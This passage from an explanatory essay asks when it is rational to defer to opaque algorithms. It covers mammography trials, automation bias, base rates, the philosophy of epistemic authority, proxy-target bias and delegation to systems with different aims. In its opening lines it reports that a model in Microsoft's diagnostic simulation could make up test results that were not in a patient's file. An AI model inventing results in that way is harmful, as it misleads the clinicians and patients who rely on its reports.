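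The simulation was also flawed because the model managing each patient's file could make up a result when a doctor or the system requested one that wasn't there. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that clinicians who reviewed 71 of the emergency cases corrected the reference diagnosis in 13. Microsoft now plans a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

The Swedish mammography trial, by contrast, followed real patients. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results for about 106,000 women. Half had standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. For the others, an AI system first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers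 by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

The researchers then counted *interval cancers*, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one.

| Per 1,000 women screened | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

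False alarms were equally common in both groups, affecting about 1.5 per cent of women without cancer, and the AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent.

The trial's main aim was to show that AI support did not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20 per cent. The rate was 12 per cent lower with AI, and the confidence interval ran from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. This rules out an increase of more than 20 per cent but doesn't establish a decrease.

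The rate of interval cancers hardly changed, so screening caught a higher share of cancers mainly because it found more of them. Some of the extra cancers might never have harmed the patient. But an expert panel in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* took the extra detections as a sign of benefit, because most were small, invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

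A hospital elsewhere can't assume it will get the same results. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a meta-analysis of AI systems reading mammograms on their own, found that the average system had an 89 per cent chance of ranking a woman with cancer above a woman without it. The researchers predicted a range of 73 to 96 per cent for a new setting, so they recommend testing a system locally before relying on it.

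### What makes a verdict checkable

The Swedish researchers could check the radiologists' verdicts because a missed cancer usually causes symptoms, whatever the radiologist thought of the mammogram. Random assignment made the two groups of women alike at the start, and nobody disputes that a screening programme should find dangerous cancers early. Nobody had to understand how the AI arrived at its scores to make the comparison, but this doesn't settle whether medicine shows that people can do without explanations.

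Bail decisions can be only partly checked, because a court never finds out when it has jailed someone harmless. Microsoft's researchers had a final diagnosis to check every case against, but only because they chose patients whose files already contained one.

The benefits office is in a worse position than any of them. When it pays a fraudulent claim, there is no visible sign of the mistake. If it stops an honest claim, it may learn of the mistake only if the claimant appeals, and people who are ill or short of money may not. Even then, the "true" answer is an investigator's finding, and the investigator may have seen the model's score. A random audit could show whether the model judges better than the caseworkers, but only if the investigators haven't seen the score or the caseworker's opinion.

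### When people supervise a system

Many institutions have a person review an algorithm's output, hoping to combine the system's accuracy with human common sense. But the reviewer may accept the output without enough scrutiny, a tendency called *automation bias*. In a 2023 study, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82 per cent of the time when the suggested rating was correct, but only 45 per cent of the time when it was wrong. The least experienced gave the right rating only 20 per cent of the time when the suggestion was wrong.

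*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI advice made their diagnoses less accurate than they were with no advice. People also defer more when an output is harder to check, which is a particular problem with opaque systems.

People may have other reasons to go along with a system. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail judges who received an algorithm's recommendations in some cases and not in others. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. Albright suggests judges may have followed the algorithm because it reduced their liability for mistakes.

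People can also rely on a system too little. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76 per cent for those who could use a language model and 74 per cent for those who couldn't. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with an AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Combining the two tended to help when people were more accurate than the AI and to hurt when they were less accurate.

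A supervisor improves on a system only if she can tell which of its outputs are wrong, and someone who is less accurate overall will often reject correct outputs and accept wrong ones. Exceptions include the top tenth of judges in the bail study. At a child welfare hotline in the United States, a fault caused the risk tool to show some incorrect scores, and staff overrode it in many of those cases.

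The Swedish programme's approach was more promising. It used the AI's score to decide how much attention each mammogram received, and at least one radiologist still read every one. According to AJMC, Gommers has said the results do not support replacing radiologists.

### How many flagged claimants are guilty?

A system can outperform the people who supervise it and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose the benefits office receives 100,000 claims, of which 1 per cent are fraudulent. Its system flags 90 per cent of the fraudulent claims and 5 per cent of the honest ones.

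| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

Of the 5,850 claimants whom the system flags, 900 are guilty, or about 15 per cent. The same result follows from Bayes' theorem:

P(fraud | flag) = (0.90 × 0.01) ÷ (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.15

The vendor could truthfully say that the system catches 90 per cent of fraud. This means that it flags 90 per cent of fraudulent claims, not that 90 per cent of the claims it flags are fraudulent, as a caseworker might assume. The second figure depends on the *base rate*, the proportion of all claims that are fraudulent. When fraud is rare, even a small error rate among honest claims can produce more false alarms than there are frauds. If 1 per cent of claims are fraudulent, the system must wrongly flag no more than about 0.9 per cent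 of honest claims for at least half of the flagged claims to be fraudulent.

The problem is hard to see from overall accuracy. The system judges about 95 per cent of the claims correctly, but an office that paid every claim without checking would be correct on about 99 per cent.

Like the list of families at risk of eviction, the flags are still useful for choosing where to look. An office that investigated the 5,850 flagged claims would find 900 frauds, compared with about 58 if it chose the same number of claims at random. Mammography works in a similar way. In the Swedish trial, the hospital gave the women it called back further tests before anyone considered treatment, and roughly seven in ten of them did not have cancer. If the benefits office stops every flagged payment before investigating, it will cut off 4,950 honest claimants.

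The office could easily miss this if it tested the system on files its investigators already found suspicious. If 15 per cent of those files were fraudulent and the system's error rates were the same as before, about 76 per cent of the claimants it flagged in the test would be guilty. Once the office used the system on everyone, only about 15 per cent of those flagged would be.

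## When is it rational to believe a judge you cannot follow?

Suppose a random audit shows that the benefits office's fraud model judges claims more accurately than its caseworkers. That supports step 2 of the argument but not yet step 3, which is about belief. A caseworker who disagrees with the model about a claim has reasons for disagreeing, and a score of 0.91 doesn't show her what is wrong with them. Patients have the same problem with doctors, and philosophers studied it for years before they considered machines. They call someone who is better placed than you to find the truth about a subject an *epistemic authority*. They disagree about what you should do with your own reasons once you have found such an authority.

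### The track-record argument

Linda Zagzebski argues that an authority's belief should replace your own reasons rather than be added to them. This view is known as *preemption*. Her main argument, which Joseph Raz devised for political authority, relies only on how often you and the authority are each right.

Suppose a system and an official both judge whether each of 1,000 claims is fraudulent or honest. The system judges 900 correctly and the official 700. Their errors are independent, so she correctly judges 70 per cent of the claims the system gets right and 70 per cent of those it gets wrong.

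| | System right | System wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official right | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| Official wrong | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

They disagree about 340 claims. If she always follows the system, 900 verdicts are correct, but if she overrides it at every disagreement, only 700 are. Raz also considered a compromise in which a person gives the authority's opinion extra weight but sometimes sticks to their own. If she overrides the system in half of the disagreements, with no special skill in choosing them, she corrects 35 of its mistakes and adds 135 of her own. That leaves 800 correct verdicts, so she would do better to defer completely.

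The argument doesn't require her to understand the system, which is why it appeals to people who defend opaque systems. But it assumes she can't tell which 70 of the disagreements she gets right.

For example, she might know that she is right on 95 per cent of claims from self-employed people, because she used to do their accounts. If the system is still 90 per cent accurate on these claims and the errors are still independent, she alone is right on 9.5 per cent of them and the system alone on 4.5 per cent, so when they disagree, she is right about two times in three. Under these assumptions, she should override the system on any kind of claim where she is more accurate, even though her overall accuracy is much lower.

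### Fifty corrupted records

She may also know which claims the system handles badly. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 claims have corrupted records because a data transfer merged the files of people with the same name. The official can spot them because the ages in the records don't match the forms. The system is right about only 10 of these claims, and she is right about 35. If she uses her own judgement on these 50 and follows the system on the other 950, the number of correct verdicts rises to 900 − 10 + 35, or 925, which is more than either could get alone.

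The gain depends on how well she recognises the exceptions. On the 950 ordinary claims, the system is right about 890 and she is right about 665, so each ordinary claim she mistakes for a corrupted one loses her an average of 0.24 correct verdicts. About 105 of these mistakes cancel the gain. Most of the bail judges in the study by Angelova and colleagues seem to have had similar difficulty recognising exceptions, since their overrides made their decisions less accurate.

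Someone who believes in preemption can accept all of this. If the official can reliably tell that the system is wrong about a kind of claim, she is the better judge of those claims and the system was never an authority on them. She should still defer completely on the other 950. This answer works if a source has authority over individual claims rather than a whole subject such as benefit fraud. However, it makes the rule harder to use, because she needs her own evidence to decide whether each claim is an exception before she can set that evidence aside.

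### Lange's objections to deferring to AI

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, accepts that some AI systems could be epistemic authorities because they are reliable and better placed to judge than their users, even if they have no beliefs. But he rejects preemption, the view that an authority's verdict should replace the user's own reasons. He argues that three familiar objections to deferring to human experts are stronger when the expert is an opaque system.

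One objection is that an authority may not have considered everything its audience knows. A patient can usually find out whether her doctor has taken her allergy into account. But a caseworker who knows only that a model is very accurate may assume it already accounts for whatever she noticed, and so not mention a fact that would have changed the verdict.

Deference can also trap people in a bad community. Someone raised in a cult, for instance, may have learned to treat its leader as an authority, and if she sets aside her own reasons, she has no way to discover the mistake. With human authorities, people sometimes notice contradictions or hesitation. Lange thinks that AI systems lack these warning signs and may also influence what information their users see. The first point seems too general, because a fraud score of 0.55 signals uncertainty, as hesitation does. But the score is a useful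 warning only if someone has checked that about 55 per cent of claims with that score are fraudulent.

The remaining objection is that a person who defers gives up her own grounds for a belief and may get nothing in return. A doctor who accepts a colleague's diagnosis can usually reconstruct some of the reasoning, because both trained in the same discipline. If she accepts a program's diagnosis without an explanation, she does not understand it and may be unable to tell when new symptoms count against it.

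Lange therefore recommends a *total evidence* view, on which the system's output is a strong reason that you combine with the reasons you already have. In practice, he suggests deferring by default and withholding or reconsidering deference in four situations:

1. The case is outside the domain in which someone has validated the system, as when an office uses a model tested on housing claims to judge disability claims.
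2. There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same error.
3. A comparably reliable person or system disagrees with it.
4. The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

The official in the example would get 925 verdicts right by following these rules. The corrupted records fall under the second or fourth condition, and on the other claims her disagreement isn't a reason to withhold deference, because at 70 per cent she is not comparably reliable. So in this example Lange's view leads to the same verdicts as preemption with exceptions, but his official keeps thinking about every claim so that she can notice when an exception arises. Lange hopes this will stop experts from losing their skills. He also sees it as a case for human oversight that doesn't rely on moral or political values. However, it would take up staff time that the office bought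 the system partly to save.

Someone could apply all four conditions without knowing how the system combines its data, but she would need to know what information it uses, what cases its developers tested it on and what mistakes it has made. A vendor that keeps these secret is a greater obstacle to sensible deference than a pattern too complex for anyone to understand. Lange thinks few current systems qualify as authorities, because most don't give users enough ways to check their reliability or notice when an exception applies. He thinks some medical imaging systems with a narrow purpose and thorough clinical testing come close.

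### What follows if only accuracy matters

Another approach judges beliefs only by their accuracy, not by whether the believer understands them. Deferring completely then means adopting the authority's probability as your own. If the model gives a claim a 0.91 chance of being fraudulent, so does the caseworker, whether she started at 0.2 or 0.6. Philosophers who defend deference this way argue that she can't expect to improve on a more accurate source by mixing in an opinion based on evidence the source already has.

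They allow an exception for new evidence. Suppose the caseworker knows that the second address on the form belongs to a hospital and the model doesn't. Her probability of fraud should be the score the model would give if its records included that fact. The philosopher Adam Elga calls an authority you treat this way a *guru*. A score of 0.91 corresponds to odds of about 10 to 1 in favour of fraud. If, among claims with this score, such an address is 20 times as common on honest forms as on fraudulent ones, the odds fall to about 1 to 2, a probability of about a third.

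This adjustment counts the same evidence twice if the model has already taken the hospital stay into account, perhaps through the claimant's sick notes. She also has to know roughly how much the new fact should change the result. She could tell a human expert about the hospital stay and ask for a second opinion. With a program, she can sometimes correct the entry and run it again, but if the form has no field for a hospital stay, she has to estimate the effect herself.

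In a much-discussed objection to complete deference, a doctor who has always given good advice tells a patient to take 4,000 pills every hour, and deference seems to require the patient to believe that she should. But if the rule is to defer to anyone she regards as an authority, she can also comply by no longer regarding the doctor as an authority on this question. Which is more reasonable depends on which belief was better supported beforehand. The patient may have been 99 per cent sure that the doctor knows best about her treatment, but she was much surer that nobody should take 4,000 pills an hour. Similarly, an official may reasonably stop trusting a model that flags every claimant in a town, even without knowing what has gone wrong with it.

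It follows that a user should also allow for the chance that she is wrong about the system. If s is the system's probability of fraud, c is the caseworker's own, and w is her confidence that the system is the better judge of the claim, she can take a weighted average:

new probability = w × s + (1 − w) × c

If s is 0.91 and c is 0.2, she should end up at about 0.84 when w is 0.9, and at about 0.56 when w is 0.5. The formula assumes that she has no evidence that the system lacks. If she has some, she also has to make the hospital adjustment.

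This defence of deference therefore supports the total evidence view in most cases, because her own opinion keeps some weight unless she is completely certain that the system is better. But the two views may differ less in practice than their names suggest. With w at 0.99, her answer is 0.90, almost the same as the system's. Much then depends on how she could know that w should be so high.

### Trusting a forecaster without copying her

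Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, worked out precisely what it takes to trust a source more than yourself. The usual principle, *Reflection*, requires you to adopt the expert's probabilities as soon as you learn them. It breaks down if the expert isn't sure of being the expert. Once you know whose probabilities are the expert's, you know something that the expert does not, so you shouldn't have exactly the same opinions. Dorst and colleagues replace Reflection with a weaker condition, *Total Trust*:

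E<sub>you</sub>(X | E<sub>expert</sub>(X) ≥ t) ≥ t

X is any quantity, such as tomorrow's rainfall, and t is any number. E stands for an estimate, and the vertical bar means "given that". So if you learn only that the expert's estimate is at least t, yours should be too, and if you learn only that it is at most t, yours should be at most t. For a yes-or-no question, X is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no, so the estimate of X is a probability.

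For example, suppose the owner of an outdoor café has compared 100 forecasts with the weather that followed and expects the pattern to continue.

| Forecast chance of rain | Days | Days with rain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 10 |
| 75% | 40 | 28 |
| 25% | 40 | 12 |
| 0% | 10 | 0 |

When the forecaster announces a 75 per cent chance of rain, it rains on 70 per cent of those days, so the owner would be wrong to copy the forecast. But it rains on 76 per cent of the 50 days when the forecast is at least 75 per cent, and on 24 per cent of the 50 days when it is at most 25 per cent. The forecasts therefore meet the condition for Total Trust about rain.

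Suppose a rainy day costs the owner £100 in lost business, and she can prevent the loss by hiring an awning for £72. If she ignores the forecasts, she expects rain on half the days and never hires the awning, so she loses £5,000 over the 100 days. If she acts on the forecaster's stated probabilities, she hires it on the 50 days with a forecast of 75 per cent or more. She spends £3,600 on the awning and loses £1,200 on the 12 other days when it rains, a total of £4,800. If she corrects for the forecaster's overconfidence, she hires the awning only when the forecast is 100 per cent. She then spends £720 on the awning and loses £4,000 on the other 40 rainy days, a total of £4,720.

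Letting the forecaster decide is therefore better than deciding without her, but using her forecast as evidence in your own decision is better still. The track-record argument shows only that deferring to her is better than relying on your own judgement alone, not that it is better than an informed use of both.

Dorst and colleagues proved that you totally trust an expert on every question if and only if, whatever decision you face, you would be at least as happy to let the expert's probabilities guide it as to use your own. A choice between two options shows why trust has this effect. Hiring the awning is worthwhile if the chance of rain is at least 0.72. On days when the forecast is that high, the average benefit of hiring it, as a share of the £100 loss, is the chance of rain on those days minus 0.72. Total Trust guarantees that this is never negative. Here it is 0.76 − 0.72 = 0.04, so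 she saves an average of £4 a day, or £200 over 50 days.

They also proved that you totally trust an expert's estimate of a quantity if and only if you expect it to be at least as accurate as your own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. A measure is reasonable in their sense if people always expect to score best on it by giving their honest estimate. Doing better on one of these measures isn't enough. In one of their examples, a person expects an expert to have a lower squared error, a common measure of accuracy, on every yes-or-no question, but still shouldn't totally trust the expert.

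A vendor's single accuracy figure doesn't show how well a model performs at the threshold an office uses. A fraud model could have a better figure than the caseworkers and still be worse at separating claims around 0.9, where the office decides whether to stop a payment. The office would have to check the model's performance at that threshold.

Trust can also be limited to one subject. In an example from Dorst and colleagues, you might trust a forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last week's bananas. The accuracy theorem covers this limited trust because it applies to one quantity at a time. For decisions that depend on a single subject, they proved that preferring the expert's guidance implies trust, and conjectured the reverse. An office could therefore trust a model's estimate that a claim is fraudulent without trusting it about anything else in the claimant's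 life.

### Can testing replace understanding?

None of these rules helps much until you have good reason to think that the system is reliable. In *Grounds for trust* (2019), Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argue that you can have such a reason without seeing how the system works. They accept that nobody can survey every step of a large computation. But on their theory, *computational reliabilism*, a belief based on the result is justified if the process behind it tends to produce true beliefs. They adapted this from the philosopher Alvin Goldman's account of ordinary beliefs. People are justified in believing what they see, for instance, because eyesight is usually reliable, even if they don't know how the retina works.

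Durán and Formanek also expect users to have reasons for thinking that a system is reliable. They list four sources of such reasons: checks that the program does what its designers intended and that its results match the world, tests of whether small changes upset those results, the history of similar systems, and the knowledge of experts. That history includes failures such as the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients overdoses because of software errors that its makers' tests had missed. Competent engineers now know to avoid some of the practices that led to those overdoses.

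Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, adds that a high test score isn't enough. He discusses a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to recognise criminals by their faces. They used about 1,850 identity photographs. Roughly 1,120 showed people with no convictions, and the rest showed people whom a court had convicted or the police wanted. The network scored 0.954 on a measure of how well it ranked the criminals' photographs above the others. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with randomly assigned labels, it did no better than chance, so the original result didn't come merely from memorising the examples.

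Durán argues that the network's classifying someone as a criminal still gave Wu and Zhang no justification for believing that he was one. What counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, and their work had no basis in what researchers know about why people commit crimes. The test also doesn't show that the network would be right 95 per cent of the time for new people, which a reliabilist might accept as justification even without that basis. The two sets of photographs could differ in ways that have nothing to do with criminality, such as how the researchers obtained them. What we know about crime makes this a far more likely explanation of the result than that the network can detect criminality.

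A system can also be reliable in one place but not another. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments and, by Durán's account, gave accurate results in the United States, though critics found some of IBM's claims exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations came close to what local doctors thought best. The local doctors could have been wrong, but Watson's American record wasn't enough to show that they were.

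The philosopher Paul Humphreys argued that a few terrible mistakes may be enough to make a system unworthy of belief, even if they hardly change its average performance. One example is a face-recognition program that places an innocent person at the scene of a murder. Another is the navigation software on the Ariane 5 rocket, which engineers had reused from Ariane 4, where it worked well. The new rocket's horizontal speed produced a number too large for the software to store, and the rocket destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch.

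Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025) answers that such errors happen when some reason for thinking the system reliable is missing, inadequate or mistaken. On Ariane 5, engineers had not properly checked that the old software suited the new flight path. Users should therefore decide in advance what would make them suspend or revise their trust. This is sensible, but it's hard to know beforehand which checks are missing, and ordinary testing often misses rare errors. If an auditor examines 1,000 random claims and finds no disastrous mistakes, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence), or about 300 disasters a year in an office that handles 100,000 claims.

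Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, object that Durán and Formanek ascribe reliability to the computer alone, when beliefs also depend on the person who reads its output. They describe a rescue robot whose screen might label an object "door, 100%". A developer who knows the program's limits would treat this with caution, whereas an inexperienced operator might feel certain that it was a door. The robot also maps radiation, but only from solid objects. A police officer who didn't know that could mistake a contaminated laboratory for a safe one, even if every reading on the map was correct. So the office should test the caseworkers and the model together, using the screens and instructions the caseworkers will have in practice.

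They also argue that the more harm a mistake would do, the more reliable a process must be to justify belief. Some defenders of computational reliabilism in medicine concede a related point, that good grounds for trusting a result are not enough to justify a doctor in acting on it.

### How can a layperson know that a track record is sound?

The woman whose payment stopped can't run an audit, and people in her position often judge an algorithm by poor clues. The philosopher Ramón Alvarado suggests, in University of Oregon's *UO data ethicist cautions against overreliance on algorithms*, that people assume algorithms are more reliable than other sources because they use mathematics. He points out that trainers can quickly teach pigeons to detect cancerous masses on X-rays, and argues that neither pigeons nor computers are a reason to get rid of radiologists. The comparison is useful because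 few people would be impressed by a pigeon's methods. They would ask how many scans it had seen, who chose them, and whether it did as well in another hospital, and they would be right to ask the same about a computer.

People don't need technical training to question a system's reported accuracy. If a vendor reports that its system judges 90 per cent of claims correctly, they can ask whether the test used a random sample of claims or only suspicious ones, whether the investigators who decided the true answers had already seen the system's scores, and whether anyone has tested the system since the rules for claiming last changed. If the answers are good, a test on 1,000 claims is easily enough to distinguish a system that is right 90 per cent of the time from an official who is right 70 per cent of the time.

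But a layperson usually can't tell whether the answers are true. Schmidt and Blatt conclude that most users, and most people affected by a system, need certifiers: institutions that test systems against recognised standards and have their own work scrutinised by other experts. Certifiers would need to know something about how each system works, so Schmidt and Blatt want developers to give them a list of its main components and design choices, along with the problems the developers expect and what they have done about them. On this view, testing can replace a full explanation of each verdict, but developers must still disclose some information about the system.

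A certificate is weak evidence that a system is sound if the certifier rarely rejects unsound ones. Suppose that half of the systems on the market are sound, and that a certifier approves 95 per cent of the sound ones and 30 per cent of the others. A certified system then has about a 76 per cent chance of being sound. If the certifier approves everything, the chance stays at 50 per cent, however thorough its reports look. A layperson can't repeat the certifier's tests, but she can find out who pays for them and whether the certifier has ever rejected a system. Schmidt and Blatt think that trusting certifiers is usually reasonable in liberal democracies, because free speech allows critics to expose misconduct. But if the vendor's contract forbids publishing the test results, the claimant has much less reason to believe the score.

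## Does a better prediction settle what should be done?

Suppose the caseworker accepts the model's score as the probability that a claim is fraudulent. She has reached step 3 of the argument, but step 4 is about what to do, which also depends on how bad each mistake would be.

### Which mistake is worse?

Let p be the probability of fraud, L₁ the loss from stopping an honest claim and L₂ the loss from paying a fraudulent one. If the caseworker stops the payment, she is wrong with probability 1 − p, so her expected loss is (1 − p)L₁. If she pays, her expected loss is pL₂. Stopping is better when (1 − p)L₁ is less than pL₂, which rearranges to

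p > L₁/(L₁ + L₂)

If the office thinks stopping an honest claim is four times as bad as paying a fraudulent one, its threshold should be 4/5, or 0.8. If it thinks the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold should be 0.5. With the same data, the office would pay a claim that scores 0.6 under the higher threshold and stop it under the lower one.

The rule also works in reverse, because any threshold t implies that L₁ is t/(1 − t) times L₂. At a threshold of 0.9, stopping an honest claim counts as nine times as bad as paying a fraudulent one, and at 0.95 it counts as 19 times as bad. An official who leaves the threshold at the vendor's default of 0.5 is treating the two mistakes as equally bad, even if she has never thought about it. She is also assuming that a stopped payment does as much harm to a household with savings as to one without.

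The best decision also depends on which options are available. Suppose L₁ is 4, L₂ is 1, and an investigation would settle the question at a cost of 0.3. For a claim that scores 0.91, stopping the payment has an expected loss of 0.36 and paying has an expected loss of 0.91, so the office should investigate. If it has no investigators, it should stop the payment.

More accurate predictions make disagreements about values less important. Offices with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.8 disagree only about claims that score between the two, and a system that could nearly always tell fraudulent claims from honest ones would give few such scores. Below that level of accuracy, a more accurate system can still lead to worse decisions if it applies somebody else's threshold.

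For example, suppose 40 out of 100 claims are fraudulent, the office still loses 4 for each honest claim it stops and 1 for each fraudulent claim it pays, and the vendor's program stops any claim that scores above 0.5. An old version can't tell the claims apart, so it scores them all 0.4 and pays them all, for a loss of 40. A new version correctly scores half of them 0.6 and the other half 0.2. It stops the 50 higher-scoring claims, including 20 honest ones, and pays the other 50, including 10 fraudulent ones. The number of correct verdicts rises from 60 to 70, but the office's loss rises from 40 to 90.

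*Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (2024) proves that this can happen whenever a decision-maker hands a choice to an agent with different aims. It also proves that she can't lose from the agent's better information if she keeps the final decision. Here the office could ignore the program's verdicts and pay every claim, keeping its loss at 40.

### What should the system predict?

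Even a perfect prediction is of limited use if it predicts the wrong thing. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial program that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care. Hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the developers had trained the program to predict each patient's costs for the following year.

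Sicker people usually need more treatment, so cost seems a reasonable substitute for illness, and the cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. But Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes it harder to get to a doctor even with insurance, and that distrust and discrimination may also reduce the care Black patients receive.

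A program that scored patients for extra care underestimated the needs of Black patients, although its developers had left race out of the data. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients whose scores were in the top 3 per cent. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. The researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the share of Black patients in the selected group from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

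They also trained new models on the same kind of data, each to predict a different outcome. Black people made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group in the model that predicted total cost, and 26.7 per cent in the model that predicted chronic illness. A buyer who judged the models by how well they predicted cost would have preferred the cost model, because its highest-risk group accounted for 16.5 per cent of all spending, compared with 12.1 per cent for the illness model.

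Human review did little to correct the problem. Doctors considered patients with scores above the 55th percentile, and 19.2 per cent of the patients who enrolled were Black. If the hospital had enrolled patients at random within each band of scores, keeping each band's enrolment rate the same, the figure would have been 18.3 per cent. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised it to 26.9 per cent.

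The manufacturer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias, according to Becker's Hospital Review. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost. This version reduced the bias by 84 per cent according to HealthExec, or 86 per cent according to Chicago Booth.

Predicting illness instead of cost still involves a value judgement. A count of chronic conditions gives a mild illness the same weight as a severe one. The sickest patients may not be the ones extra care would help most, so a hospital has to decide whether to give priority to need or to benefit. The benefits office has a similar choice, because its list of suspects would depend on whether it predicted which claims investigators will find fraudulent, how much money it could recover, or which claims contain any error, including honest ones.

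### When extra data improves the wrong prediction

A poor choice of target also weakens the argument's first step, that more data leads to better judgement. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that extra data can make a model better at predicting its target but worse at predicting what people care about.

The main example is a model that predicts arrests rather than crimes, because nobody has complete records of crime. Suppose two people have been arrested equally often, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably committed fewer offences, because fewer offences lead to the same number of arrests there. If the neighbourhood has little effect on crime, she is also less likely to offend again. But she may still be more likely to be arrested. In that case, adding neighbourhoods to the data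 would raise her score when it should fall.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, developers should leave out a fact if it is related to the target and to the true outcome in opposite directions, once they have accounted for the other facts. They found the same problem in a synthetic version of the health data that Obermeyer and colleagues released. They trained one model to predict cost from 150 variables and another from 128, leaving out past spending and demographics. The smaller model identified more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases, however many places the programme had.

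Developers chose a substitute target because they lacked records of the true outcome, so they usually can't check for this in their own data. Besides correlations, they need some understanding of how the records came about, such as where the police patrol or who can easily see a doctor.

### Delegating to someone with different aims

Economists have studied a general version of this problem since 1977, when Bengt Holmström asked how much freedom to give an agent who knows more than you but wants something different. Ottaviani (2000) works through a simple case in *The Economics of Advice*.

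Suppose the office gives emergency grants to households that need anything from £0 to £1,000, with every amount equally likely. It measures its loss by the square of the error, so an error twice as large is four times as bad. If x is the amount a household needs, in thousands of pounds, and the office knows nothing about x, the best it can do is give everyone £500. Its average loss is then

∫₀¹ (½ − x)² dx = 1/12 ≈ 0.083

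Now suppose a system predicts each household's need exactly, but its developers trained it on the awards of a more generous charity, so it always gives b more than the office thinks right. The loss from letting it decide is b². Delegating is better than guessing only if b² is less than 1/12, so b must be below 1/(2√3), or about 0.29. The office should accept a system that overpays everyone by £200 but not by £300.

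This limit is lower if the office already knows something. If it could tell whether a household needed more or less than £500, its loss without the system would be only 1/48, and it should delegate only if b were below about 0.14. The limit also falls if the system's information is less reliable. In another version of Ottaviani's model, the agent sees the true amount with probability t and otherwise sees a random number, and cannot tell which. The loss from delegating is then (1 − t²)/12 + b², so the office should delegate only if b is below about 0.29t.

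The office could also ask for advice and make the decision itself, but this may work badly with a human adviser. If she wants larger grants and knows that the office will adjust her figures downwards, she has a reason to exaggerate, and the office can't tell exactly what she knows. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, shows that delegating is better than asking for advice unless the conflict of aims is too large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty. But a fixed program's figures stay the same even if the office plans to correct them. If the office knows that the program always adds £200, it can subtract £200 and give every household the right amount. Dessein's reason for delegating is therefore weaker when the adviser is a simple program.

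This correction works only if the office knows the bias. Ottaviani shows that if it doesn't, the expected loss from delegating is the average of b². Suppose the system is equally likely to overpay or underpay everyone by £400. Its average bias is zero, but the expected loss is 0.16, almost twice the loss from giving everyone £500. Uncertainty about the system's aims is therefore a reason not to delegate, just as a known bias is.

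People may also be confidently wrong about a system's aims. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) asked people to make choices about risk, generosity and waiting for money, and then to predict what the language model GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user. In every problem, the average prediction was closer to people's own choices than to the model's. People also tended to expect the model to choose as they had, and those with more experience of AI were no more accurate. He and colleagues show that such mistakes can lead people to delegate too much. Newer models may be closer to the average person, but a single answer still can't match the wishes of people who disagree.

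Holmström's solution was to limit the agent's choices. If the system overpays by £200, the office can cap grants at £800. Households that need less than £600 still get £200 too much, but those that need more all get £800, which is right on average for that group. The office's loss falls from 0.04 to about 0.029. If the office sets the best cap for each bias, delegating is worthwhile until b reaches 0.5. Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation under Unknown Bias*, finds that a single cap is also best when the size of the bias is unknown, if the decision-maker is risk-averse enough.

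These limits apply to each kind of decision separately. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) shows that being willing to delegate every possible decision to an agent requires near-perfect agreement in values, as well as the Total Trust in the agent's beliefs that Dorst and colleagues described. Delegating a particular kind of decision can make sense with much less agreement, if the agent knows sufficiently more than the person delegating. The office might reasonably let a system choose which claims to investigate but not which families lose their income.

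### Can people set the values and leave the prediction to the system?

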